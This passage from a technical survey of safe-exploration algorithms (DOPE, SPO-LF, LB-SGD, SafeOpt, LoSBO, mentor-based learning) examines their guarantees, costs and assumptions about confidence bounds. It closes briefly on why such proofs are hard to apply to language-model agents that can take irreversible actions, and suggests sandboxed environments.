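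The bound is large even for small problems. In one test, a wireless base station streams media to a device whose buffer holds 20 packets. The problem has 21 states, two actions and ten steps per episode, and the baseline uses 1 of a budget of 5. Without constants and logarithms, the formula for the baseline phase gives about 550,000 episodes. The regret bound takes about as many episodes to fall below 10 per episode, which is the most the agent could lose in one.

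In the simulations, DOPE never exceeded the budget and had much less regret than OptPess-LP, an earlier algorithm with the same safety guarantee. OptPess-LP was so cautious that it chose the baseline for long periods. Another method, AlwaysSafe, also avoided violations but has no regret guarantee.

DOPE therefore makes full exploration affordable only where the list of states is short, and its budget limits only the average cost.

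### Recognising danger from a distance

A robot on a large map has too many states to learn about one by one, but it may be able to see what lies ahead. Wachi, Wei and Sui, in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, use this in an algorithm called SPO-LF. The agent moves on a finite map and knows where each action leads. It measures reward and safety only where it stands, but its sensors also show the features of nearby states, such as the distance to an obstacle. The safety of a state s is

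g(s) = μ(φₛ · θ),

where φₛ lists the d features of the state, θ contains d unknown coefficients, and μ is a known increasing function. The reward has the same form. A measurement in one place therefore provides information about every place with similar features, however far away. Safety can also change abruptly between neighbouring places, for example where a pedestrian is standing, which a speed limit on the constraint would not allow.

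SPO-LF follows the path with the highest optimistic reward as long as it can certify the next state. When it could not, an early version often stayed where it was indefinitely, like the filtered agent on the number line. Wachi and colleagues therefore added a rule that sends the agent towards the most uncertain states it can safely visit whenever the next state on its path is not certified.

Their main theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the agent is safe and close to optimal in all but T* time steps, where

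T* = t* + |Z|.

Here t* is the time the agent needs to learn the coefficients, and |Z| is the number of states it could safely reach. The proof covers the case where the extra rule keeps taking over until the agent has explored the whole safe region. The bound therefore still depends on full exploration, although it adds the number of states instead of multiplying that number by the size of a batch of measurements.

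"Close to optimal" is also a loose standard. Suppose there are five features, the reward is linear in them, the noise parameter is 0.1, the horizon is 1,000 steps and the discount factor is 0.999. At 95% confidence, the theorem allows a shortfall of about 180 after 1,000 steps, when the highest possible total is about 630.

If μ is not linear, the safety theorem also requires a large amount of initial data. For a logistic μ with the same noise, the same number of features, and a coefficient vector of length 1, it requires at least about 55,000 samples. The agent must get these samples from somewhere else or collect them inside a large enough initial safe set.

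The experiments used far less data. On a 25 by 25 grid with a linear μ and 10 initial samples, SPO-LF took no unsafe actions and learned faster than a method that first expanded the safe region and then pursued the reward. It learned faster still with a wider field of view. In a navigation task with a logistic μ and 40 initial samples, it took no unsafe actions in 200 runs and earned about as much reward as three standard methods that did take unsafe actions.

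### Moving downhill without mapping the safe set

The algorithm that Usmanova and colleagues propose, LB-SGD, keeps no list of safe decisions and fits no Gaussian process. It starts at a decision with a known margin and moves in small steps that reduce a loss f. To stay safe, it minimises

B(x) = f(x) − η log q(x),

where η is a small positive number. The second term is a log barrier. It grows without limit as q falls to zero, so its slope pushes the agent away from the edge of the safe set. If there are several constraints, each gets its own term.

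Before each step, the agent repeats its measurements to estimate the values and slopes of f and q at its current position. If it can measure only values, it gets the slopes by comparing nearby points. It then moves no further than

a / (2|v| + √(aM)),

where a is a lower bound on q, v is the slope of q in the direction of the step, and M is a known limit on how quickly that slope can change. This rule ensures that a single step can at most halve q. With v = 1 and M = 2, the agent may move 0.076 when a = 0.2, but only 0.009 when a = 0.02. A union over all steps and constraints then gives the safety theorem: with probability at least 1 − δ, every decision the agent tries is safe.

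To bound the learning time, the proof counts progress instead of information. Until the slope of B is close to zero, every step lowers B by at least about 0.09Cη³, where C is a constant. B cannot fall below its minimum, so the number of steps from the starting point x₀ is at most

11 (B(x₀) − min B) / (Cη³).

Learning uses up the improvement still available. The amount available depends on the task, and a safe region where the loss is high does not increase it.

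In a non-convex problem, LB-SGD is guaranteed to reach only an approximate KKT point. At such a point, the slope of the loss is either close to zero or almost entirely blocked by the constraints, so no small safe step would reduce the loss much. A far better decision may still exist elsewhere. The agent in Berkenkamp's second example has to try a very poor policy to certify the best one, and a method that always moves downhill would not normally do that.

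In a convex problem, the loss has no separate local minima and the safe set is a single region without holes or indentations. For such problems, the theorem guarantees that LB-SGD comes within ε of the best decision in the whole safe set. The bound depends on the distance from the start to the optimum, the diameter of the safe set, the number of constraints and the limits on the slopes. It contains neither a count of safe decisions nor an information capacity, so adding useless safe decisions doesn't change it as long as the other quantities stay the same. Convex problems are therefore an exception to the claim from 2019.

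The agent pays for this in measurements. Because the slope of the barrier contains a division by q, a small error in q has a large effect near the edge, and the agent has to repeat each measurement on the order of 1/η⁴ times. If it can measure only values, the totals are of the order of

- d²/ε⁶ measurements for convex problems;
- d²/ε⁷ for non-convex problems.

With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, these come to 100 million and a billion. For convex problems with known constraints, a comparable method needs only d²/ε³. Usmanova and colleagues call the extra factor of 1/ε³ the "price of safety". They know of no lower bound for convex problems with unknown constraints, so a better algorithm might reduce this factor.

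The constants can be an even bigger problem. Suppose there is one constraint, whose slope near the edge may be as small as a tenth of its maximum. If the maximum slope and M are both 1, B can fall by at most 1, and η = 0.1, the formula allows about five billion steps. That number grows exponentially with the number of constraints. However, the number of measurements grows only like d² with the number of dimensions d, whereas for Gaussian process methods it may grow exponentially. In experiments by Usmanova and colleagues, LB-SGD solved high-dimensional problems on which LineBO, a Gaussian process method designed for many dimensions, struggled.

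### How local the targeted rates are

*Transductive Active Learning* gives a bound that replaces the capacity of the whole domain with γ_{A,S}, the information that measurements in S can provide about the targets A. Under the assumption of diminishing returns, the bound is local for targets that the agent can measure directly. After n measurements, the variance at such a target is at most a constant times γ_{A,S}(n)/n, where the constant depends only on the noise and the prior variance.

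Safe exploration also needs to learn about targets outside S, which the agent cannot yet try. The first step of the proof for these targets is to find how many measurements in S would be enough to predict the target almost as well as knowing the function everywhere on S. That number depends on γₙ, the capacity of the whole domain, and on the number of points in S divided by the smallest eigenvalue of their kernel matrix. This eigenvalue is close to zero when some points are nearly redundant. For two points with a kernel value of 0.99, the eigenvalue is 0.01. The theorem is stated in terms of γ_{A,S}(n), but the last line of the proof for targets outside S contains γₙ.

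A further difficulty arises when the safe set grows. The analysis divides the run into stretches in which S stays the same and targets can only drop out. After a stretch of Δ measurements, the most that another measurement could reveal about the targets is at most

α γ_Δ / Δ,

where α is 1 or less if returns diminish. The smaller capacity γ_{A,S} may replace γ_Δ only in a stretch that begins before the first measurement. In later stretches, the agent already has data, and old data can make a new measurement more informative about the target. In the earlier example with two instruments, a reading of the offset was useless until the agent had read the other instrument. The proof therefore falls back on the information available about everything the agent might measure.

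The local rate thus applies only until the safe set first grows, and only to targets inside that set. The agent chooses measurements to serve the task throughout, which probably explains its good results in experiments.

### Experimenting only when no action is certified

An agent could also explore only when it has to, without regard to the task. For example, the method in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* tests uncertified inputs only when it has no certified one, and it needs no backup policy. Otherwise, it applies the certified input closest to the one the machine's ordinary controller proposes.

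The theorem assumes that, in every state, some input beats the minimum safe rate of change of the safety function h by at least ε. The agent's test asks for only ε/2 and therefore has to pass once the model is accurate enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system stays safe and the agent stops experimenting after at most N measurements, where N is the first number large enough that

N > C β²γ / ε²,

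with β and γ evaluated at N. The capacity γ again covers all states and inputs.

Safety here depends on the learning time, whereas most methods with a backup policy are safe however slowly they learn. The system keeps moving while the agent experiments, so all N experiments have to fit into the time before the system could reach the edge of the safe set. With ε = 1, N = 1,000 and a relevant safety margin that can shrink by at most 10 units per second, the agent has to take a measurement at least every 0.0001 seconds. With a loose bound on N, the designer therefore has to use faster sensors. (The paper prints the condition on the measurement interval with the inequality reversed, but its explanation and experiments both require short intervals.)

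In the simulations, the agent took up to 100,000 measurements per second. A car needed to experiment for about six seconds before it could always certify an input, and a quadrotor needed about two. The quadrotor then hovered for the rest of the 50-second run. Over 100 runs from different starting states, the method failed less often than one that experimented with random inputs, but it sometimes failed when it measured too slowly.

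The theorem guarantees safety and a limited number of experiments, but not optimality. The paper explicitly leaves control performance aside. It suggests collecting more data whenever performance is unsatisfactory, but does not bound how long that would take.

### Asking someone who knows

An agent that can ask for help does not have to experiment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter suggested leaving exploration to a mentor, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove guarantees for this approach in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each of T rounds, the agent faces a situation x, described by n numbers, and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these chances across the rounds. The agent has no initial safe set and never observes the chances.

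To use the mentor's answers in new situations, it needs an assumption called local generalisation. If μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action a in situation x, and π(x) is the mentor's choice, then

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

Advice for a similar situation is almost as good as advice for this one. If L = 0.1 and the two situations are 0.01 apart, following the old advice adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

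Plaut and colleagues prove that, even under this assumption, any agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. This holds even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and picks which action is right in each one independently. For example, suppose L = 1 and there are a million rounds, 10,000 equal sections and two actions. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and it guesses wrongly there about half the time. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but about 450,000 of them leave the agent with roughly a 0.001% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

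The agent can succeed if it also knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. The paper measures simplicity by the class's Littlestone dimension, or by its VC dimension if situations do not concentrate too heavily in small areas. Both dimensions describe how freely the class's policies can assign actions to situations.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. In each round it draws a policy according to these weights. It asks the mentor in a few rounds chosen at random, and whenever the mentor has not yet recommended the proposed action in a similar situation. The random questions make mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the risk each one adds. If mistakes occur in a share ε of the T rounds and each adds at most Lε^(1/n) to the risk, the total added risk is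 about LTε^(1+1/n). With the right choice of ε, this total shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), apart from a logarithmic factor. The chance of a catastrophe over the entire run therefore approaches the mentor's own as T grows.

The share of rounds with questions shrinks much more slowly, roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is how many numbers describe each situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it falls to 10% after a million rounds when n = 1 and after ten billion when n = 2.

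The learning is local in that the bound on the number of questions depends on the distances between the situations that occur, and the agent never has to learn about places it does not encounter. But the guarantee compares the agent only with its mentor, who may be far from optimal, over the same sequence of situations. It therefore does not penalize an agent for steering itself into a bad position. The 2024 paper left open whether a similar result holds for MDPs with irreversible actions and no resets, where the agent has to earn a high reward as well as survive.

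| Approach | Main assumption | Promise | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe linear bandits | Linear reward and constraint; baseline with a margin | Safe; loss bound without a count of safe decisions | Slight curvature can make distant decisions unsafe |
| DOPE | Finite states and actions; baseline below the budget | Safe on average; regret grows like √K | Bound grows with every state |
| SPO-LF | Known moves; visible features determine safety | Safe; near-optimal except for T* steps | T* includes the whole safe region |
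| LB-SGD, convex | Convex loss and safe set; known limits on slopes | Safe; within ε of the best safe decision | About d²/ε⁶ measurements |
| LB-SGD, non-convex | Known limits on slopes; a way back from every edge | Safe; no small move helps much | May miss far better decisions |
| Targeted measurements | Diminishing returns | Safe; near-optimal after a finite time | Rate is local only inside the first safe set |
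| On-the-fly exploration | A safe input always exists; very fast measurements | Safe; limited number of experiments | No promise about performance |
| Asking a mentor | Local generalisation; simple class of policies | Almost as safe as the mentor | Many questions; no comparison with the best policy |

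## Whether the assumptions hold on real systems

The safety theorems for SafeOpt, GoOSE and most of their successors assume that the confidence intervals contain the true constraint at every decision throughout the run. To compute such intervals, a designer needs the right kernel, a limit on the noise, and a bound B on the constraint's RKHS norm, which measures how sharply the constraint can vary. A formula then gives the multiplier β, which sets the width of the intervals.

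In experiments, researchers usually pick β by hand. Berkenkamp's pendulum study used 2 and GoOSE used 3. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler and colleagues list 2 for SafeMDP, 3 for GoSafe and 4 for GoSafeOpt, and report that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of also used a hand-picked value. These values can be far too small. For a fixed function, the formula for β adds a noise term to B, the bound on the function's norm, so a constraint with a norm of 10 needs a β above 10.

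Many implementations, including the one on Berkenkamp's drone, also certify decisions without using the Lipschitz constant L. A single confidence interval that is too high at an unsafe decision is then enough to put that decision in the safe set.

### Running SafeOpt with a guessed multiplier

Fiedler and colleagues measured how often a function leaves its confidence interval when β = 2. They generated 100 functions with an RKHS norm of 10 and, for each one, 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements. The Gaussian process had the correct kernel. On average, the function left the interval at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the number of failures depended heavily on the function.

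An interval that misses the function does harm only if the agent acts on it, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. They gave the agent a valid limit on how fast the function can change and 20 rounds per run, and ran each version 10,000 times on each of 100 functions of one variable. The table includes their own variant, LoSBO, which certifies decisions without the Gaussian process. The final score is the value of the agent's chosen decision, on a scale from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the function's maximum.

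| Version | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, β from a norm of 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, β from a norm of 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, β from a norm of 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
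| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The formula was set to allow a 1% chance of failure. With a norm of 2.5, the average failure rate was below 1%. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, and on the worst function the agent failed at more than 13 times the allowed rate.

Overestimating the norm also causes problems. With twice the true norm, the intervals were so wide that two thirds of runs never got started. Even with the correct norm, 30% of runs never got started, and the agent never failed in a million attempts, which suggests that the formula is more conservative than necessary for functions like these.

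A wrong kernel can also make the confidence intervals too narrow. Suppose the agent has measured one decision exactly, and the next decision is 0.2 away. If the correct kernel is squared exponential with a length scale of 0.1, the standard deviation at the next decision is 0.99, almost as large as before the measurement. If the designer sets the length scale to 0.4 instead, the standard deviation drops to 0.47, and the interval is less than half as wide as it should be. Fiedler and colleagues saw safety violations when they made the length scale four times too long.

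Designers often fit the length scale to data, and at the start all the data come from the initial safe set. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, expect the sharpest changes to lie in the unsafe areas. Their example is a system that multiplies its deviation from a target by a constant at every step. After 100,000 steps, the deviation nearly vanishes if the constant is 0.9999 but grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.0001. An agent that has only seen settings well below 1 has no sign of this difference in its data.

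### A speed limit in place of the norm

Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to turn ordinary engineering knowledge into a bound on the RKHS norm, except in trivial cases. They argue that safety should rest on assumptions a practitioner can judge. LoSBO uses two: the speed limit L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error. After a reading y at decision x, the agent certifies every x′ for which

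y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0.

If the reading is 0.5, E = 0.1 and L = 2, everything within a distance of 0.2 is safe. The Gaussian process still chooses what to measure, but a bad model can now only slow the agent down. If L and E are correct, the agent is certain to stay safe whatever value of β the designer chooses.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests taking L from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. The agent cannot simply estimate L by experiment first, because those experiments would already have to be safe. Fiedler and colleagues concede that an overly cautious L restricts exploration, as an overly cautious norm bound does, but L is easier for an engineer to interpret because it is a maximum slope.

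LoSBO loses SafeOpt's guarantee of full exploration. The proof of that guarantee relies on intervals that shrink with repeated measurement, but LoSBO certifies from single readings and never averages them. In the tests, E was twice the largest possible error, so y − E was always below the true value by at least that maximum, however often the agent repeated the measurement. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some pathological cases, though they never saw one. The agent is therefore safe under checkable assumptions, but there is no bound on how long it takes to learn.

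### Estimating the norm from data

Other researchers keep the norm and try to estimate it. But data alone give only a lower bound, so an upper bound always needs a further assumption. The smoothest function through exact measurements cannot have a larger norm than the true function, but the true function may have a narrow dip between two measurements that makes its norm much larger.

Tokmak and colleagues generate 1,000 random functions that fit the agent's data and compute the norm of each. They discard a limited number of the largest norms (fewer than 80 with their settings) and use the largest remaining norm as B. As the agent collects more data, the random functions can vary less and the estimate tightens. In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated the norm only twice.

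The safety theorem multiplies the probability that the norm estimate is high enough by the probability that the intervals are valid given that estimate. With the settings used in the experiments, these are 90% and 99%, so the theorem guarantees a safe run with a probability of about 89%, which is weak for a robot that must not crash. There is also a 1% chance that the random functions were an unlucky sample.

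The theorem also assumes that the true function's norm behaves like one more draw from the process that generated the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior on the unknown function. If the random functions are smoother than the real constraint, the norm estimate will be too low. The designer has to guess a distribution instead of a number, although the data can correct part of the guess. Like Fiedler and colleagues, they prove safety and leave optimality and regret to future work.

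*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) instead assumes that the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. In that case, the lower bound approaches the true norm at a predictable rate as the measurements get denser. Suppose the squared norm of the smoothest fit is 80 when the largest gap in the data is 0.2, 90 when the gap is 0.1, and 95 when it is 0.05. Each halving of the gap halves the shortfall, so the limit is 100 and the true norm is 10.

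Wenzel and colleagues fit such a curve to the data, and a second version of their method aims for an upper bound on the norm. In 16 tests where the true norm was known, the second version's estimate fell below it only once, by about 0.002%. The theory is exact only in the limit, so they describe the method as somewhat heuristic for finite data.

The method requires noise-free measurements on a dense grid, with up to 513 points for one variable and 6,561 for two, and every measurement must be safe to take. An agent that could safely take them all would not need a method for safe exploration. The method suits functions that a computer can evaluate offline, such as the chemical reactor control law that Wenzel and colleagues used as an example.

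Tighter error bounds could also help, since wide intervals kept SafeOpt from starting. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (2025) derives a new bound for Gaussian noise.

### What more variables cost

SafeOpt and related algorithms check every decision on a grid, which Fiedler and colleagues consider impractical beyond about three variables. In eight dimensions, a grid with only six points per axis has about 1.7 million points, but neighbouring points are still 0.2 apart on axes from 0 to 1. The kernel Tokmak and colleagues used has a value of only 0.14 at that distance, so a measurement at one point gives almost no information about the next, and the agent can hardly certify anything new as safe.

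Tokmak and colleagues simulated an agent that had to adjust a pre-trained policy by adding a constant to each of its outputs. In tasks with six and eight outputs, SafeOpt barely explored, even with a low norm that let it take more risks. Their method instead places small cubes around each measured decision and gives each cube its own grid and norm estimate. With this method, the agent improved the reward in all six tasks without a safety violation. However, the proof treats each cube separately, and an agent that relies on many norm estimates has more chances for one of them to be too low.

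Fiedler and colleagues avoid the grid in a variant of LoSBO called LoS-GP-UCB. LoSBO's safe set is a collection of balls around past measurements, so a standard optimiser can search each ball directly for the most promising decision. The variant also drops expanders, so it does not systematically enlarge the safe set.

The bounds on learning time are affected more than the computation is. With the squared exponential kernel and eight variables, the information capacity γ grows like (log n)⁹. Ignoring constants, this is larger than n until n reaches about 25 trillion, so the bounds don't usefully limit how long the agent will take in any realistic run. Safety is less affected, because newer formulas compute β from the data the agent has collected and do not need γ.

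Large data sets are a further problem, since the computing time for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Approximations are much faster, but a safety proof needs an error bound that holds over the whole domain at once, and the usual approximations lack one. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) gives such a bound for a model built from a fixed set of sine and cosine waves. The bound has the same form as the one for an exact Gaussian process, plus terms for the part of the function that the waves cannot represent. Using more waves makes these terms smaller.

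They used the model in SafeMPC, the controller that always keeps a way back to a safe region, on a simulated pendulum. The agent explored about as well as it did with an exact Gaussian process, and its computing time hardly changed as the data set grew. With two state variables and 95% confidence for each, the theorem guarantees that a run is safe with at least 90% probability.

This closes one gap between theorem and practice, but the bound still contains the RKHS norm. Jagdt and colleagues estimated this norm offline from noise-free samples of the model's error, which are easy to get in simulation but rarely available on a real machine. They also fitted the kernel to the initial safe data and kept it fixed. The waves lie on a regular grid of frequencies, so the number needed for a given accuracy rises quickly with the number of variables.

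The larger experiments with ActSafe and SOOPER estimated uncertainty from the disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks instead of from a Gaussian process. But networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. The theorems for ActSafe and SOOPER either assume that the confidence intervals are valid or derive valid ones for Gaussian processes. A designer can check the ensemble against held-out data, but those data come from places the agent has already visited, and safety depends on the intervals at the places it is about to visit.

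### How much a clean record proves

Still, accidents have been rare in published experiments. Berkenkamp's drone flew 30 times without an unsafe setting, GoSafe's pole never fell, and SOOPER's race car stayed within its safety constraint. Tokmak and colleagues tuned two settings of a real pendulum's controller over 30 rounds without a failure. Fiedler and colleagues accept that a fixed β can be a useful rule of thumb. These results suggest that many real systems are easier to explore safely than the worst function the theorems allow for.

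Records this short cannot establish that a method is reliable. In the tests by Fiedler and colleagues, SafeOpt with β = 2 was unsafe in 3.95% of runs on average. A researcher who tried it once on each of ten such functions would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no violation. Even 30 independent trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% per trial, at 95% confidence. How the researcher chose β also matters, because someone who settles on a value after a few crashes has used those crashes for tuning, and safe exploration is meant for systems where crashes are unacceptable.

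An agent can also stay safe while its intervals are wrong. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) simulated systems that the designer knows only through a linear approximation. A Gaussian process learns the rest. At each step, the controller looks for an input that reduces an energy-like function under every error that is plausible under the model. In a system with two state variables, the agent completed 12 iterations without a violation, and its certified region grew by about 28%.

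During the first three iterations, however, the model's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value at only 37% of the test points. The safety rule used a β of about 2.5, which makes its intervals only 1.3 times as wide as the 95% intervals. Valid intervals therefore cannot explain why nothing went wrong early on. The ordinary stabilising controller, which the agent follows as closely as it can, is probably much of the reason.

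Tonini and colleagues also simulated three connected water tanks whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. The agent kept to these limits for about 2,000 seconds. Without the safety rule, one level fell to 44.8%, only 0.2 percentage points below the limit, so the test was fairly mild. When no input satisfies the safety condition, the controller may relax it with a penalty, and the theorem covers only the steps where this isn't necessary. Tonini and colleagues recommend regularly checking the intervals against held-out data and widening them where the checks fail.

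The choice of β also affects the evidence on learning speed. With wider intervals, the agent needs more measurements before it can certify anything. When Fiedler and colleagues replaced β = 2 with the valid formula, the final score fell from 89% to 82%. GoOSE's savings over SafeMDP could be larger or smaller with a valid β.

### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model might edit files, run commands or send emails, and some of these actions can't be undone. To apply the proofs to such an agent, its designer would have to supply three things that a drone's designer can at least approximate.

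The first assumption is a known safe set. A command that is harmless in one folder can destroy the only copy of something in another, so the designer would have to certify each command together with the circumstances in which it is run. The agent also needs a constraint it can measure. A drone's tracking error grows before the drone crashes, but deleting a file doesn't show how close the agent came to deleting the wrong one.

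The assumption of valid confidence bounds is probably the hardest to satisfy, because the bounds depend on similar actions having similar effects. Two commands that differ by a single character can do completely different things. If measuring one action gives no information about any other, γ grows in proportion to the number of measurements, and the bounds on learning time no longer guarantee that exploration ends. A model's own risk estimates may be right most of the time, but their past accuracy doesn't bound the risk of the next action.

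Developers can restrict the environment so that a mistake does little lasting harm, instead of certifying that exploration is safe. For example, they can give the agent only copies of files and no internet access.
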